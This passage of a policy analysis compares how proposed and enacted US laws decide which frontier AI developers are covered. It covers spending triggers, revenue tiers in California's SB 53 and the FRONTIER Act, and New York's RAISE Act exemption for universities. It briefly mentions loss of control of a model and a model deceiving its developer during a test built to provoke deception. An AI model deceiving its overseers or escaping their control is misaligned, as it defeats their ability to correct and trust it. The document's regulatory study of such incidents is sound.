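A rule that counts planned spending can cover a developer before it spends the money, though outsiders will find a plan harder to verify than last year's accounts. Coverage can also lapse too early. A developer that spends $2 billion in 2026 and $500 million in each of the next two years would be covered in 2026 and 2027 but not in 2028, even though it might still have every model it had built.

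The $1 billion threshold is high compared with the cost of a training run. At the 2026 price of about $175 million for 10^26 operations on H100 chips, $1 billion would buy 5.7×10^26 operations. Salaries and smaller experiments take up much of a real budget. But a developer that spent $900 million on research, including $500 million on one run, could use 2.9×10^26 operations on that run, nearly three times the American compute threshold, without being covered by the law.

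Ball and Ramakrishnan see a high threshold as an advantage because it spares start-ups and lets regulators concentrate on a few companies. They also expect it to need fewer updates, since the leading companies change more slowly than their models. The FRONTIER bill, since introduced in Congress, includes spending tiers.

### Banks and drugs

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare banks with drug companies to show that entity-based regulation is not unusual. American law regulates many financial institutions according to their size and other characteristics. Drug law instead regulates the product, and each new drug has to satisfy the regulator.

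Ball and Ramakrishnan explain the difference by how the products behave. Developing a drug takes years and the process changes little. Once a pill has left the factory, nothing the company does is likely to make it more dangerous. A bank provides its services continuously, and a failure in its internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight. They think frontier AI resembles banking, because a model used by hundreds of millions of people constantly faces new attacks, and its safety depends on how the developer monitors it and responds.

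The comparison fits open weights much less well than it fits a model that the developer keeps on its own servers. Once a developer has published the weights, it can no longer monitor or correct the copies that others run, so the decision to release matters more than anything it does afterwards. That decision resembles approving a drug, except that users can also alter the product.

### What financial regulators have learned

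Financial regulators have debated whether to regulate entities or activities since before AI policy existed. *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation* (Borio, Claessens and Tarashev, 2022), a paper by three economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, classifies financial rules by what they constrain. A limit on the size of a mortgage relative to the price of the house constrains one activity. A capital requirement constrains a combination of activities, because it ties the risks a bank takes in lending to the way it funds itself.

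They find that neither kind of rule is better in general. Activity rules work better if the failure of an activity could itself cause a crisis and regulators can control that activity on its own. Entity rules work better if the danger comes from a combination of activities inside one firm, which is common in banking.

Applied to AI, this test divides the cases fairly well. Stolen algorithms, insiders and interacting models involve the whole organization, so entity rules suit them better. Testing how well a model can attack computers, or fine-tuning one on virology data, could be dangerous even in a tiny organization that does nothing else, so an activity rule makes more sense there.

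The classification also casts doubt on the label "entity-based" for the $1 billion threshold. Borio and colleagues would still call a rule on payment services activity-based if it were stricter for firms with a larger market share. A threshold for AI research spending is similar because it picks out whoever does the most of one activity. In the sense used in financial regulation, the entity-based part of the proposal is its duties on governance, security and staff.

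Several specialists in finance want rules for both firms and activities. Kress, McCoy and Schwarcz (2019), in *Regulating Entities and Activities*, cite the crisis of 2008, when trouble at the insurer AIG and the investment banks Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers spread through the financial system. They call it "deeply misguided" to treat activity rules as a substitute for supervising such firms. Kress (2019) also told the US Senate that American regulators couldn't apply an activity rule uniformly because they have gaps in their authority over insurance, hedge funds and financial technology. The Congressional Research Service's *Activities-Based Regulation and Systemic Risk* also notes that the two approaches can be combined.

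American policy has nevertheless gone back and forth. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, created after the crisis, can vote to place an individual financial company that isn't a bank under Federal Reserve supervision. In 2019 it decided to address risky activities first and to single out companies only if that failed. It replaced this guidance in 2023, then proposed in March 2026 to bring back the activities-first approach (Federal Register, 2026). According to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) of a July meeting, the council was still working on the final version. None of this required Congress to change the law. An entity trigger that depends on officials' judgement can fall into disuse in the same way, which is an argument for writing a numerical threshold into the statute.

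An article in Lawfare describes another proposal that draws on financial regulation, which the US executive branch is considering. It would create a self-regulatory organization, an industry body whose rules bind its members with the force of law. All frontier developers would have to follow its rules, and could appeal to a government supervisor and then to the federal courts. The government would still need a test for who counts as a frontier developer.

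### Small developers and large dabblers

Bommasani and colleagues, whose report to California's governor appeared three weeks before the Carnegie paper, take a less favourable view of developer-based thresholds. They warn that generic measures of company size miss small organizations, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, that build influential and possibly risky models. Even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI might look small by headcount. The same measures would cover enormous companies in other industries that are only trying out AI.

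The warning about large companies barely applies to Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, because the proposal counts only spending on advanced general-purpose AI. A supermarket chain with $100 billion in revenue and a modest chatbot project would fall far below the threshold.

The warning about small developers does apply. In its technical report on the V3 model, DeepSeek put the cost of the final training at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Its total research budget was certainly larger, but outsiders don't know whether it exceeded $1 billion. A threshold based on compute, the usual alternative, would do no better, because the model size and quantity of data in the same report imply roughly 3×10^24 operations, about 3% of the American threshold. DeepSeek therefore illustrates what any threshold based on resources can miss, but it gives little reason to prefer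 compute to spending.

### Splitting a company to stay under the threshold

Ball and Ramakrishnan answer two objections to their proposal. One is that a developer could divide its research among several companies that each spend less than $1 billion.

Supporters of the proposal reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with businesses that split into separate companies to avoid rules. Courts can disregard the legal separation between a company and its owners, or combine the assets of related companies in a bankruptcy. Labour law can treat several companies as one employer, and banking law looks at who controls whom. With so few companies at the frontier, an attempt to hide one would also be unusually obvious.

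The reply is convincing for a company that splits itself up, but tests of common control work less well when the partners are independent. Three companies and a national laboratory could each spend $400 million on a shared model without any of them controlling the others, and the sample wording doesn't provide for adding their spending together. A legislator could fix this by counting all spending on a joint project, but that would move the trigger back towards the activity.

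### When dangerous capability spreads

The other objection is that dangerous capabilities may not stay limited to large developers. If a model well behind the frontier can help someone make a biological weapon, a law that covers only frontier developers misses much of the danger.

Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the largest developers would still need their own rules, because the most advanced systems would pose risks that others didn't. This is a plausible argument that regulating large developers would remain necessary, but the objection is that it would not be enough. They concede that objection almost entirely, writing that they have no "very good answer" to the risks from systems behind the frontier. They think another entity-based law might work while those systems belonged to a manageable number of firms, but they doubt that this would last. They also warn that strict limits on possessing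 powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international coordination. Their most confident suggestion is to invest heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

Their reply on evasion is therefore much stronger than their other reply. How much the weakness matters depends on how quickly capabilities spread. In late 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, using a different method, it estimated an average lag of about three months. Both figures describe general ability, and the lag for a specific dangerous ability, such as helping someone work on a virus, could be longer or shorter.

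A lag of three months would be awkward for the proposal, because Ball and Ramakrishnan want regulation mainly to give society early knowledge of new risks. If covered developers reported every quarter, a comparable open model might be available by the time officials had read about a new capability. That model would also count as frontier AI under Brundage and colleagues' definition, which includes systems up to a year behind the state of the art. A small organization that modified it could be working with frontier AI and have no duties under a spending trigger.

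The objection also applies to compute thresholds, since fine-tuning a downloaded model takes little compute. It is a reason to prefer activity triggers that describe the hazardous work itself, such as training a model on data about dangerous viruses. Ball and Ramakrishnan say little about this option, because they mostly compare their proposal with rules on models and rules on uses.

### What the proposal implies for universities

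Ball and Ramakrishnan barely discuss universities, and their sample wording, which covers any "individual or entity", does not exempt them. Universities hardly need an exemption, because only work on advanced general-purpose AI counts. Some American universities spend more than $1 billion a year on research across all fields, but no university department has a budget on that scale. Without an exemption, legislators would not have to define a university or decide whether a spin-off company still belongs to one.

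A rule this simple would cover almost no academic work on AI, however dangerous. A large company could also pay a university to do a risky project. The money would probably count towards the company's spending, but the company's duties on security and staff would not clearly extend to the university's laboratory.

Public supercomputers make it harder to measure a developer's spending. If a government gives a university free computing time worth $300 million, it isn't obvious that the university has spent anything. A law could count the market value of the time, but it would then need rules for estimating that value.

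The hybrid version would affect universities much more, because training a single model with 10^26 operations, or with $100 million worth of compute, would bring the whole developer under regulation. At a university, the rules might then cover the hospital and the history department. In a similar case, Borio and colleagues think large technology companies may need to move their financial services into separate legal entities, so that financial rules don't spread to the rest of the business. A university could similarly put its largest AI projects into a separate body, although regulators would still have to watch what passed between that body and the university.

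### The four test actors under a spending trigger

Company A spends $2 billion a year on AI research, so it would be covered if more than half of that went to advanced general-purpose models. Its revenue of $800 million would make no difference. Unlike the Commerce Department's draft, the law would apply before Company A had planned any particular run, and its duties could extend to small experiments, internal deployment and staff vetting.

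The proposal would not cover Consortium B. Its run of 1.2×10^26 operations costs about $210 million at 2026 H100 prices, far below $1 billion even if the public supercomputer's time counts at full market value. Its corporate sponsor might be a covered developer, but the sponsor's duties would not necessarily govern what the university did with the weights. The hybrid version would cover Consortium B if the consortium or one of its members counted as the developer. A version that required both a large run and $1 billion in spending would not cover it.

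Evaluator C is also outside the law. A firm of 40 people won't spend $1 billion on research, and its tests are probably not "intended to develop or train" a model. The law could still affect it through its clients. A covered developer might have to disclose its safety tests, or show that it checks a contractor's security before handing over a model with the safeguards switched off. If all of Evaluator C's clients were small developers, the law wouldn't affect it even indirectly.

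Researcher D spends about $17,500 on compute, and neither the university nor the start-up is likely to approach the threshold, so it doesn't matter which of them employs the professor that afternoon. The developer of the original model might be covered, and might have had to assess the risks before publishing the weights, but it can't control what Researcher D does with them now.

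## California's law and the FRONTIER bill in Congress

By July 2025, when the Carnegie paper proposed a trigger based on spending, California had already tried once to regulate frontier models and was working on a second bill. Over the following year, other states and then Congress borrowed California's wording. All of these texts use a threshold of 10^26 operations, but the drafters changed the accompanying condition from the cost of the training run to the developer's revenue, and then to the developer's spending on AI.

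### SB 1047 and the cost of one model

SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Developers would have calculated the cost from average cloud prices, so a company that owned its chips could not have claimed a lower figure. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would also have taken on duties. The duties would not have depended on the developer's size, so a university and a trillion-dollar company would have needed the same safety plan and the same ability to shut the model down before starting the same run.

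The cost condition limited the effect of cheaper chips. At the 2026 price of $4 an hour for a B200, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $125 million and meets both conditions. If the price fell to $3, the run would cost about $93 million and the bill would not have covered it. The condition kept the duty on developers that could afford a very expensive run, even though it depended on the cost of the run rather than any characteristic of the developer.

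Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, although a smaller, specialized one could be just as dangerous. He also wanted more attention to where people use a model. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold and so also leaves out smaller models. Its duties are much lighter, which probably did more to help it become law than any change in what triggers them.

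### Who is a frontier developer under SB 53

The California Department of Technology has published the three definitions that SB 53 depends on. The first, for a frontier model, counts the operations in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Two stages of 6×10^25 operations each therefore add up to a frontier model, whereas the Commerce Department's draft rule had left open whether to add stages together. The definition no longer includes the $100 million condition.

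A "frontier developer" is a person who has trained a frontier model or "initiated the training" of one, and who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations of computing power. Buying the chips or hiring the staff does not make a company a frontier developer. A company that starts a training run planned at 2×10^26 operations becomes one on the first day, when it has used almost none of them. If it had planned only 8×10^25 operations, it would stay outside the law until it decided to go past 10^26.

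Under this wording, the duty begins when the research does, but it depends on an intention that outsiders can't see. A company that abandons its run at 5×10^25 operations presumably drops out of the definition, because it has not passed the threshold and no longer intends to.

To count as a frontier developer, a developer must itself use the required computing power. Someone who downloads a finished frontier model and fine-tunes it for a few thousand dollars has modified a model above the threshold but has not used 10^26 operations, so they do not become a frontier developer. SB 1047 had a separate threshold for fine-tuning that would have covered some of these people.

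A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are, broadly, organizations under the same control. All revenue counts, including revenue unrelated to AI.

### What the two groups owe

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares SB 53 with similar state laws and with a draft bill in Congress. All of them divide duties in broadly the same way. Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new frontier model when it releases the model, including details such as its intended uses and restrictions. Every frontier developer must also report critical safety incidents. California's deadline is 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger.

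A large frontier developer must also write and publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, protects its model weights and decides whether to use a model internally. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days. Large developers also have to send California periodic summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their own models internally. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation.

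The revenue threshold matters most before release. A large developer's framework has to cover models that only its own staff use. A smaller frontier developer that trains a model and never releases it has few duties unless something goes wrong. Neither has to notify the state before starting a training run, although the Commerce Department's draft would have required advance notice.

### Universities and the revenue threshold

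None of SB 53's three definitions mentions universities or non-profits, whereas New York's law explicitly exempts universities. In California, the word "person" would normally include a private university. A public university could argue that the word excludes it, because California courts have sometimes held that a general word like this leaves out public bodies.

A university that does count as a person would probably become a large frontier developer as soon as it started a large enough training run. Its gross revenue includes tuition, research grants and hospital income, which at many research universities total well above the $500 million threshold. A start-up with $3 billion from investors and no sales would have fewer duties than that university for an identical model.

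This is an odd result for a threshold meant to identify developers with money. The compute condition exempts most of the large organizations that Bommasani and colleagues worried about, since few retailers or universities will ever train a frontier model, but it doesn't exempt one that does.

A company that funds part of a university's project would not normally control the university, so the two would not be affiliates and the law would not add the company's revenue to the university's. If the university set up and controlled a separate body for the project, the law would count their revenues together. A body that no single member controlled might have almost no revenue of its own.

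### California's yearly review

SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to reconsider the three definitions every year, with its first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. The department takes comments from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies, then reports to the legislature, but it can't change the definitions itself. Comments for the first review were due by 1 June 2026.

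Three of the criteria closely match the tests of timing, measurability and outside checking that Bommasani and colleagues proposed. The definition of a frontier developer is hard for outsiders to check because it relies on intention.

The statute also sets an aim for each definition. The definition of a large developer should cover "well-resourced frontier developers", which gives the department a good reason to question revenue as the measure, because a laboratory that has raised billions from investors has plenty of resources even if its sales are low. The statute also directs the department to align its recommendations with any definition in federal law, so far as this suits the purposes of SB 53. If Congress adopted a test based on spending, California would have a reason to follow.

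### Illinois, Utah and the June draft

Illinois SB 315, passed in 2026, adds audits to the Californian model. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it requires independent third-party audits of large frontier developers only, and sets up no licensing system for the auditors. Small frontier developers must report incidents within 72 hours but don't need an audit. Utah considered a bill with the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, but it died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

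In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Its definition of a large frontier developer used the same revenue figure as California's law, $500 million in the preceding calendar year, including affiliates. But the draft also added a revenue test to the basic definition of a frontier developer, so a developer that trained a frontier model would not qualify unless it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue.

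The draft would have exempted low-revenue developers from its duties entirely, whereas California's law only reduces their duties. A laboratory with $40 million in sales could have trained the most capable model in the world without having to file even an incident report with the federal government. A research university would easily have met the revenue threshold.

### Three tiers in the FRONTIER Act

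Seven weeks after the draft, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a much shorter bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026). It drops the revenue test from the basic definition. A frontier developer is any entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. The two upper tiers require both revenue and spending, totaled across the developer and its affiliates over the previous 36 months.

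| Tier | SB 53 (2025) | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations and more than $50 million revenue last year | More than 10^26 operations |
| Large | More than $500 million revenue last year | More than $500 million revenue last year | More than $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months |
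| Very large | None | None | More than $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI spending in 36 months |

The FRONTIER bill's thresholds cover three years instead of the one year in California's law, so they are lower than they look. Revenue of $50 million over 36 months averages less than $17 million a year, a thirtieth of California's figure. The spending threshold averages $333 million a year for the large tier and about $3.3 billion for the very large tier.

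The longer period also makes coverage more stable. A developer that spends $2 billion in one year and very little in the next two stays in the large tier until the first year falls outside the 36-month period. But only past spending counts, so a new company spending $250 million a month would take four months to reach $1 billion. It would then have 90 days to meet most of the duties, and by then its first large model might be finished.

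All three tiers must publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified model, and must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. These incidents include theft of the weights, loss of control of a model and harm from a catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from certain causes, such as help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack without human oversight.

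Large developers must also publish and follow a risk framework that meets federal minimum requirements, pay for a yearly audit of whether they follow it, and send summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. Officials have no express power to reject a statement, so the requirement is closer to registration than to a licence.

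Very large developers must also hire an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. The organization assesses whether the developer's safety measures are good enough and reports to the government at least every six months.

The bill's most severe power applies to all three tiers. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order lasts up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days unless the Secretary renews it. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for ten years. The yearly audit, by contrast, applies only to frontier developers with $1 billion in spending. The difference makes sense, because an audit costs every large developer money each year and an emergency order should be rare.

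### What counts as spending, and whose

The bill counts money "paid or incurred" for developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI. Staff, failed runs and small experiments all count, and a company can't reduce the total by spreading chip costs over several years in its accounts. Safety tests count too, so a developer near the threshold would move slightly closer to it by testing more, though the effect is too small to discourage many tests.

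The total includes spending on every kind of AI, so a carmaker that has spent $1 billion on driver assistance and then trains one frontier model would immediately enter the large tier, even though almost none of its spending was on frontier models. The Carnegie proposal avoids this by counting only research on advanced general-purpose models, but that category is harder for an accountant to apply.

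The phrase "paid or incurred" probably covers computing time that a developer pays for in shares, but not free time on a public supercomputer. The bill doesn't specify how to divide the cost of a data centre that both trains models and serves customers.

AI spending would be harder for outsiders to check than revenue, which auditors already examine. The disclosure statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not spending or training compute. A company would therefore decide for itself whether it had entered a higher tier, and the government would have to notice any mistake.

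Counting affiliates prevents the simplest evasion, in which a rich company trains its models in a subsidiary that has no sales. But the bill defines affiliates as entities where one controls the other "through an intermediary", or where both are under common control through one. Read literally, this excludes a parent that owns a laboratory directly. The usual legal definition covers both direct and indirect control, and the sponsors presumably meant the same. The June draft had identical wording, which wasn't corrected when the bill was rewritten.

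Even with that fixed, affiliation depends on control, which the bill does not define. An investor that supplies most of a laboratory's money and computing power but holds a minority of the votes might not be an affiliate. Its revenue would then not count toward placing the laboratory in a higher tier.

### A laboratory with no sales

The difference between revenue and spending is largest for a company that does research for years before selling anything. Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised several billion dollars without a product.

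A hypothetical laboratory with no affiliates trains a frontier model in its first year. It spends $5 billion that year, $6 billion in the second and $8 billion in the third. It has no revenue in the first year, $20 million in the second and $300 million in the third. At the start of the third year, its totals for the FRONTIER Act are $11 billion in spending and $20 million in revenue. A year later, they are $19 billion and $320 million.

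| Rule | Start of third year | Start of fourth year |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Frontier developer, not large | Frontier developer, not large |
| June 2026 draft | Outside the law | Frontier developer, not large |
| FRONTIER Act | Lowest tier | Large |
| FRONTIER Act without the revenue conditions | Very large | Very large |

By the start of the third year, the laboratory has passed the higher spending threshold, yet the FRONTIER Act does not require it to publish a framework or report on internal use, the duties that matter most for a company that never releases its models. It would enter the middle tier once its sales of any kind reached slightly more than $50 million, and it would need a further $4.7 billion in sales to reach the top tier. If a large technology company had controlled it from the start, the parent's revenue would have put it in the top tier as soon as its spending reached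 $10 billion.

Revenue has little bearing on theft, sabotage or the loss of control of a model inside a company, which can happen before the company has any customers. A defender of the revenue condition could say that revenue shows how many people depend on a company's models, and so how much damage a faulty one could do, but that is a reason to look more closely at models on sale.

Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill but calls the double condition a loophole. He wants a developer to count as very large if it passes either the revenue or the spending threshold. That change would cover the invented laboratory. It would also cover any university that trained a single model just above 10^26 operations and had more than $5 billion in revenue over three years, as many large universities with hospitals do. The university would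 have to hire a licensed verification organization for a project costing perhaps $200 million. Keeping only the spending threshold would close the loophole without covering that university.

### Why the test changed

The sponsors have not directly explained the move from revenue to spending. The closest is a remark by Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. He praised the bill for "tying coverage to substantial AI research and development investments", which he said would spare smaller innovators from federal red tape. His claim holds only for the upper tiers, since a frontier developer with a tiny budget would still have to file incident reports, though in practice nobody with a tiny budget can train a frontier model.

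King says the sponsors responded to criticism of the June draft by reserving the closest scrutiny for the very largest developers. The figures support his account. Under the draft, $500 million in yearly revenue was enough to require a licensed verification organization. The bill requires one only if a developer averages more than three times that revenue and spends at least $10 billion. But most of the published criticism concerned the draft's limits on state law, and it is unclear whether anyone outside Congress asked for a spending test.

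The change has won over some critics. King quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who had called the draft "net-negative as written" but later described the FRONTIER Act as "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Bullock was judging the whole bill, including its emergency powers and narrower limits on the states, so his praise is weak evidence for the tiers.

King's other complaint is that the Commerce Department could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. The same limit applies to the revenue and spending thresholds. The bill tells officials to choose levels that include the developers whose work presents catastrophic risk, but if a better training method made a model trained with 5×10^25 operations dangerous, they would need a new law from Congress to cover it. King proposes letting officials move the threshold in both directions, and also covering models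 that score high enough on designated tests. The first change is simple and hard to object to. The second would cover some dangerous models that fall below the compute threshold, but usually only after someone had trained them.

### State law and the bill's prospects

The FRONTIER Act would also limit what states can require, and this limit covers many more developers than the bill's own duties do. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. For this purpose, a developer is any entity that builds, trains or owns an AI model of any size. A company with a specialized biology model trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations would have no duties under the bill, and its state could not add a rule requiring it to disclose catastrophic risks.

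The bill's effect on existing state laws is less clear. King writes that the bill overrides new state rules. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the override clause as aimed at closely related statutes, such as SB 53, New York's law and Illinois SB 315. If that reading prevailed, a university in California would move from SB 53's large tier to the lowest federal tier, because the federal spending test would keep it out of the higher tiers without any exemption.

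Trahan has since changed course. On 19 November 2026 she released a new summary under which federal law would set a minimum and stricter state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text of the rewritten bill was not yet public at the end of November, so the tiers might change as well. A federal minimum would leave developers with two sets of thresholds, so a company with $600 million in yearly revenue and little AI spending could count as large under California's law but not under the federal one.

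At a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association argued for one national approach, as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Doug Fiefia, the Republican behind Utah's failed bill, opposed broad limits on state law, but he too would have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

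The bill was introduced on 23 July and referred to two House committees, neither of which had voted on it by early September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. Their prospects may be better by then. Democrats won both chambers in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Trahan will be in the majority, but Obernolte, the bill's first-named sponsor, will not.

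### The four test actors under SB 53 and the bill

Company A is a large frontier developer under California's law because its model used 3×10^26 operations and its revenue of $800 million exceeds the $500 million threshold. The June draft would have treated it the same way and required a licensed verification organization to examine it. Three years at its present size would give Company A $2.4 billion in revenue and $6 billion in AI spending, which would put it in the FRONTIER Act's large tier, well below the top tier on both measures. It would have to register, publish a framework and pay for an audit of whether it followed the framework, but no licensed body would have to judge whether the framework itself was good.

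Consortium B has passed the compute threshold in both texts, unless some of its operations came from failed runs, which neither definition covers. In California, its status depends on how its members organized it. If the university is the developer, or controls the developer, its revenue probably makes the project large, so the university would need a risk framework. If no member controls the consortium, it may only have to issue a report at release and report any incidents.

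The FRONTIER Act is clearer. Even if the run were valued at its full market price of about $210 million, the consortium would be in the lowest tier unless the university had spent about $800 million on other AI work in three years. Publishing the weights counts as releasing the model, so the consortium would have to publish its report by then. An emergency order could stop the weights from being published. An order issued after publication would bind the consortium, its affiliates and anyone knowingly acting with them, but not a stranger who had already downloaded the weights.

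Evaluator C trains nothing, so it isn't a frontier developer under California's law or the bill. Under the bill, giving a model to an outside firm mainly for evaluation doesn't count as releasing it, so the client needn't publish a report first. A model's deception of its developer also doesn't count as an incident if it happens during a test designed to provoke deception. If Evaluator C lost control of a client's model, the client would have to report it. It is harder to say whether the test incidents of 2026 would have qualified as reportable.

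Evaluator C could take on duties of its own by becoming a licensed verification organization or a subcontractor to one. This is an activity trigger, since it applies to whoever does such assessments. The bill's licence conditions cover independence, methods and qualifications. None expressly addresses keeping a dangerous model contained during a test, although the Commerce Department could add such a rule.

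Neither California's law nor the bill covers Researcher D, because the model stays well below 10^26 operations even with its original training included. Starting from an open model above 10^26 wouldn't change that in California, where the developer must itself use that much computing power, and probably wouldn't under the bill, which has similar wording. The professor's two jobs don't matter either, because neither the university nor the start-up has trained a frontier model.

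## New York's exemption for universities

A private university that trained a frontier model in California would probably owe the same duties as a large company. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations but exempts universities. The legislature passed the act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to change it. When she signed it, she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amended version, S8828, on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.

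### The version passed in 2025

The 2025 text, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), placed all its duties on a "large developer", meaning a person that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train such models. A large developer had to publish a safety protocol before deploying a frontier model and could not deploy one that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

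Accredited colleges and universities did not count as large developers "to the extent that such colleges and universities are engaging in academic research". This wording combines an actor test with an activity test. A company doing the same research would fail the actor test because it isn't an accredited college or university, and a university selling a chatbot service would fail the activity test because that isn't academic research.

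The words "to the extent" allow a university to be exempt for some of its work and covered for the rest. New York has also used an all-or-nothing exemption, in Hochul's Executive Order 62, which paused permits for very large data centres in July 2026 but left out facilities "primarily used for research", as Columbia University's *Empire AI* explains. A data centre that spends 60% of its time on research would presumably be completely exempt from that order, whereas the RAISE Act would still cover a university's commercial work if it made up only 5% of the total.

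Dividing a university's work this way is fairly easy if each project has its own model, but much harder if two projects share one. For example, a university might train a frontier model to study how such models reason, publish the results, and then let its hospital use the model to answer patients' questions. The 2025 text counted using a model as deploying it, so the hospital's use would have required the university to write a safety protocol for a model its researchers had already trained under the exemption.

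Neither version of the act defines academic research. A court could ask whether the results will be published, who is paying, who will own the model or whether students take part, and the answers might support different conclusions. American export controls define a similar exemption more precisely. They exempt "fundamental research", which is roughly research whose results are ordinarily published and on which the researchers have accepted no proprietary or security restrictions. New York's Department of Financial Services, which has broad power to write rules under the amended act, could adopt a similar definition.

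### Transferring the rights to a model

Under the 2025 text, if a person transferred full intellectual property rights in a frontier model, including the right to resell it, and kept none of those rights, the recipient became the large developer and took on the duties.

The clause applied to any seller, but it mattered most for universities. Without it, a university laboratory could have trained a model under the exemption and then handed the model over to a company. The company would have owned a frontier model without having trained one, so it would not have counted as a developer.

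A transfer gave duties to the recipient from then on, and nothing in the clause made the university's earlier research lose its exemption. Some lawyers read the clause as a condition of the exemption, but the wording doesn't support this. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes universities as exempt only if they don't later transfer the rights to commercial entities, and Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* limits the exemption to research "not subsequently assigned to another party".

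The clause would also have been easy to avoid, because it applied only if the seller kept no rights at all. A company could have paid a university to train a model and taken every commercial right, while the university kept the right to use it in teaching. The company would not then have counted as the large developer, and the university could have claimed that the training was academic research. An exclusive licence would have had the same effect. Even with a complete transfer, the company's duties would have started only once it had the model, so nobody would have had to report a theft of the weights from the university before then.

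### What the amendment changed

The amended act, published by the New York State Senate (2026), exempts "accredited colleges and universities in New York state" to the extent that they are "engaging in academic research regarding artificial intelligence models". The new phrases "in New York state" and "regarding artificial intelligence models" both narrow the exemption.

The first phrase excludes universities elsewhere. The act can still apply to them because it covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in New York. If a private university in Massachusetts published the weights of a frontier model and a company in Manhattan ran it, the university would have no exemption. It is unclear whether a university based in another state could qualify through a New York campus.

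The second phrase could exclude a lot of science. A team that trains a frontier model to design proteins is doing academic research with an AI model, but arguably not research "regarding" one. Many academic projects use AI in this way. HR&Advisors' *Empire AI Impact Analysis* (2025) counted 139 projects on New York's shared academic supercomputer, including 47 in biotechnology and life sciences and 40 in manufacturing and clean technology. None is likely to involve a frontier model, but they show how much research a strict reading could exclude. The legislature probably intended a looser reading.

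The amended act drops the transfer clause and borrows California's definition of a frontier developer, which depends on who trains the model. According to DWT's guide, companies that only license, host or build on other people's models don't qualify. A company that buys a finished frontier model from a university therefore has no duties as its developer, even if it buys all the rights. All that remains of the old clause is a requirement that large developers renew their registration when ownership of a model changes. Only large developers have to register, although another provision could be read to cover a buyer because it penalizes "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" without registering, a term the act never defines.

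The amendment replaced the spending test for large developers with California's revenue threshold of $500 million. It also added California's lower tier, under which smaller frontier developers must write a short report on each release and report critical safety incidents. The state can impose fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but only on large developers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* points out that these maximums are a tenth of the original amounts.

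For private universities, a lot depends on whether a frontier project counts as academic research. As in California, many exceed the revenue threshold because of hospital and other income, so they would immediately become large developers if the project didn't count, but wouldn't even have to report incidents if it did. Legislators could have exempted universities from only the upper tier, which would have solved the problem of hospital revenue while keeping the basic duties.

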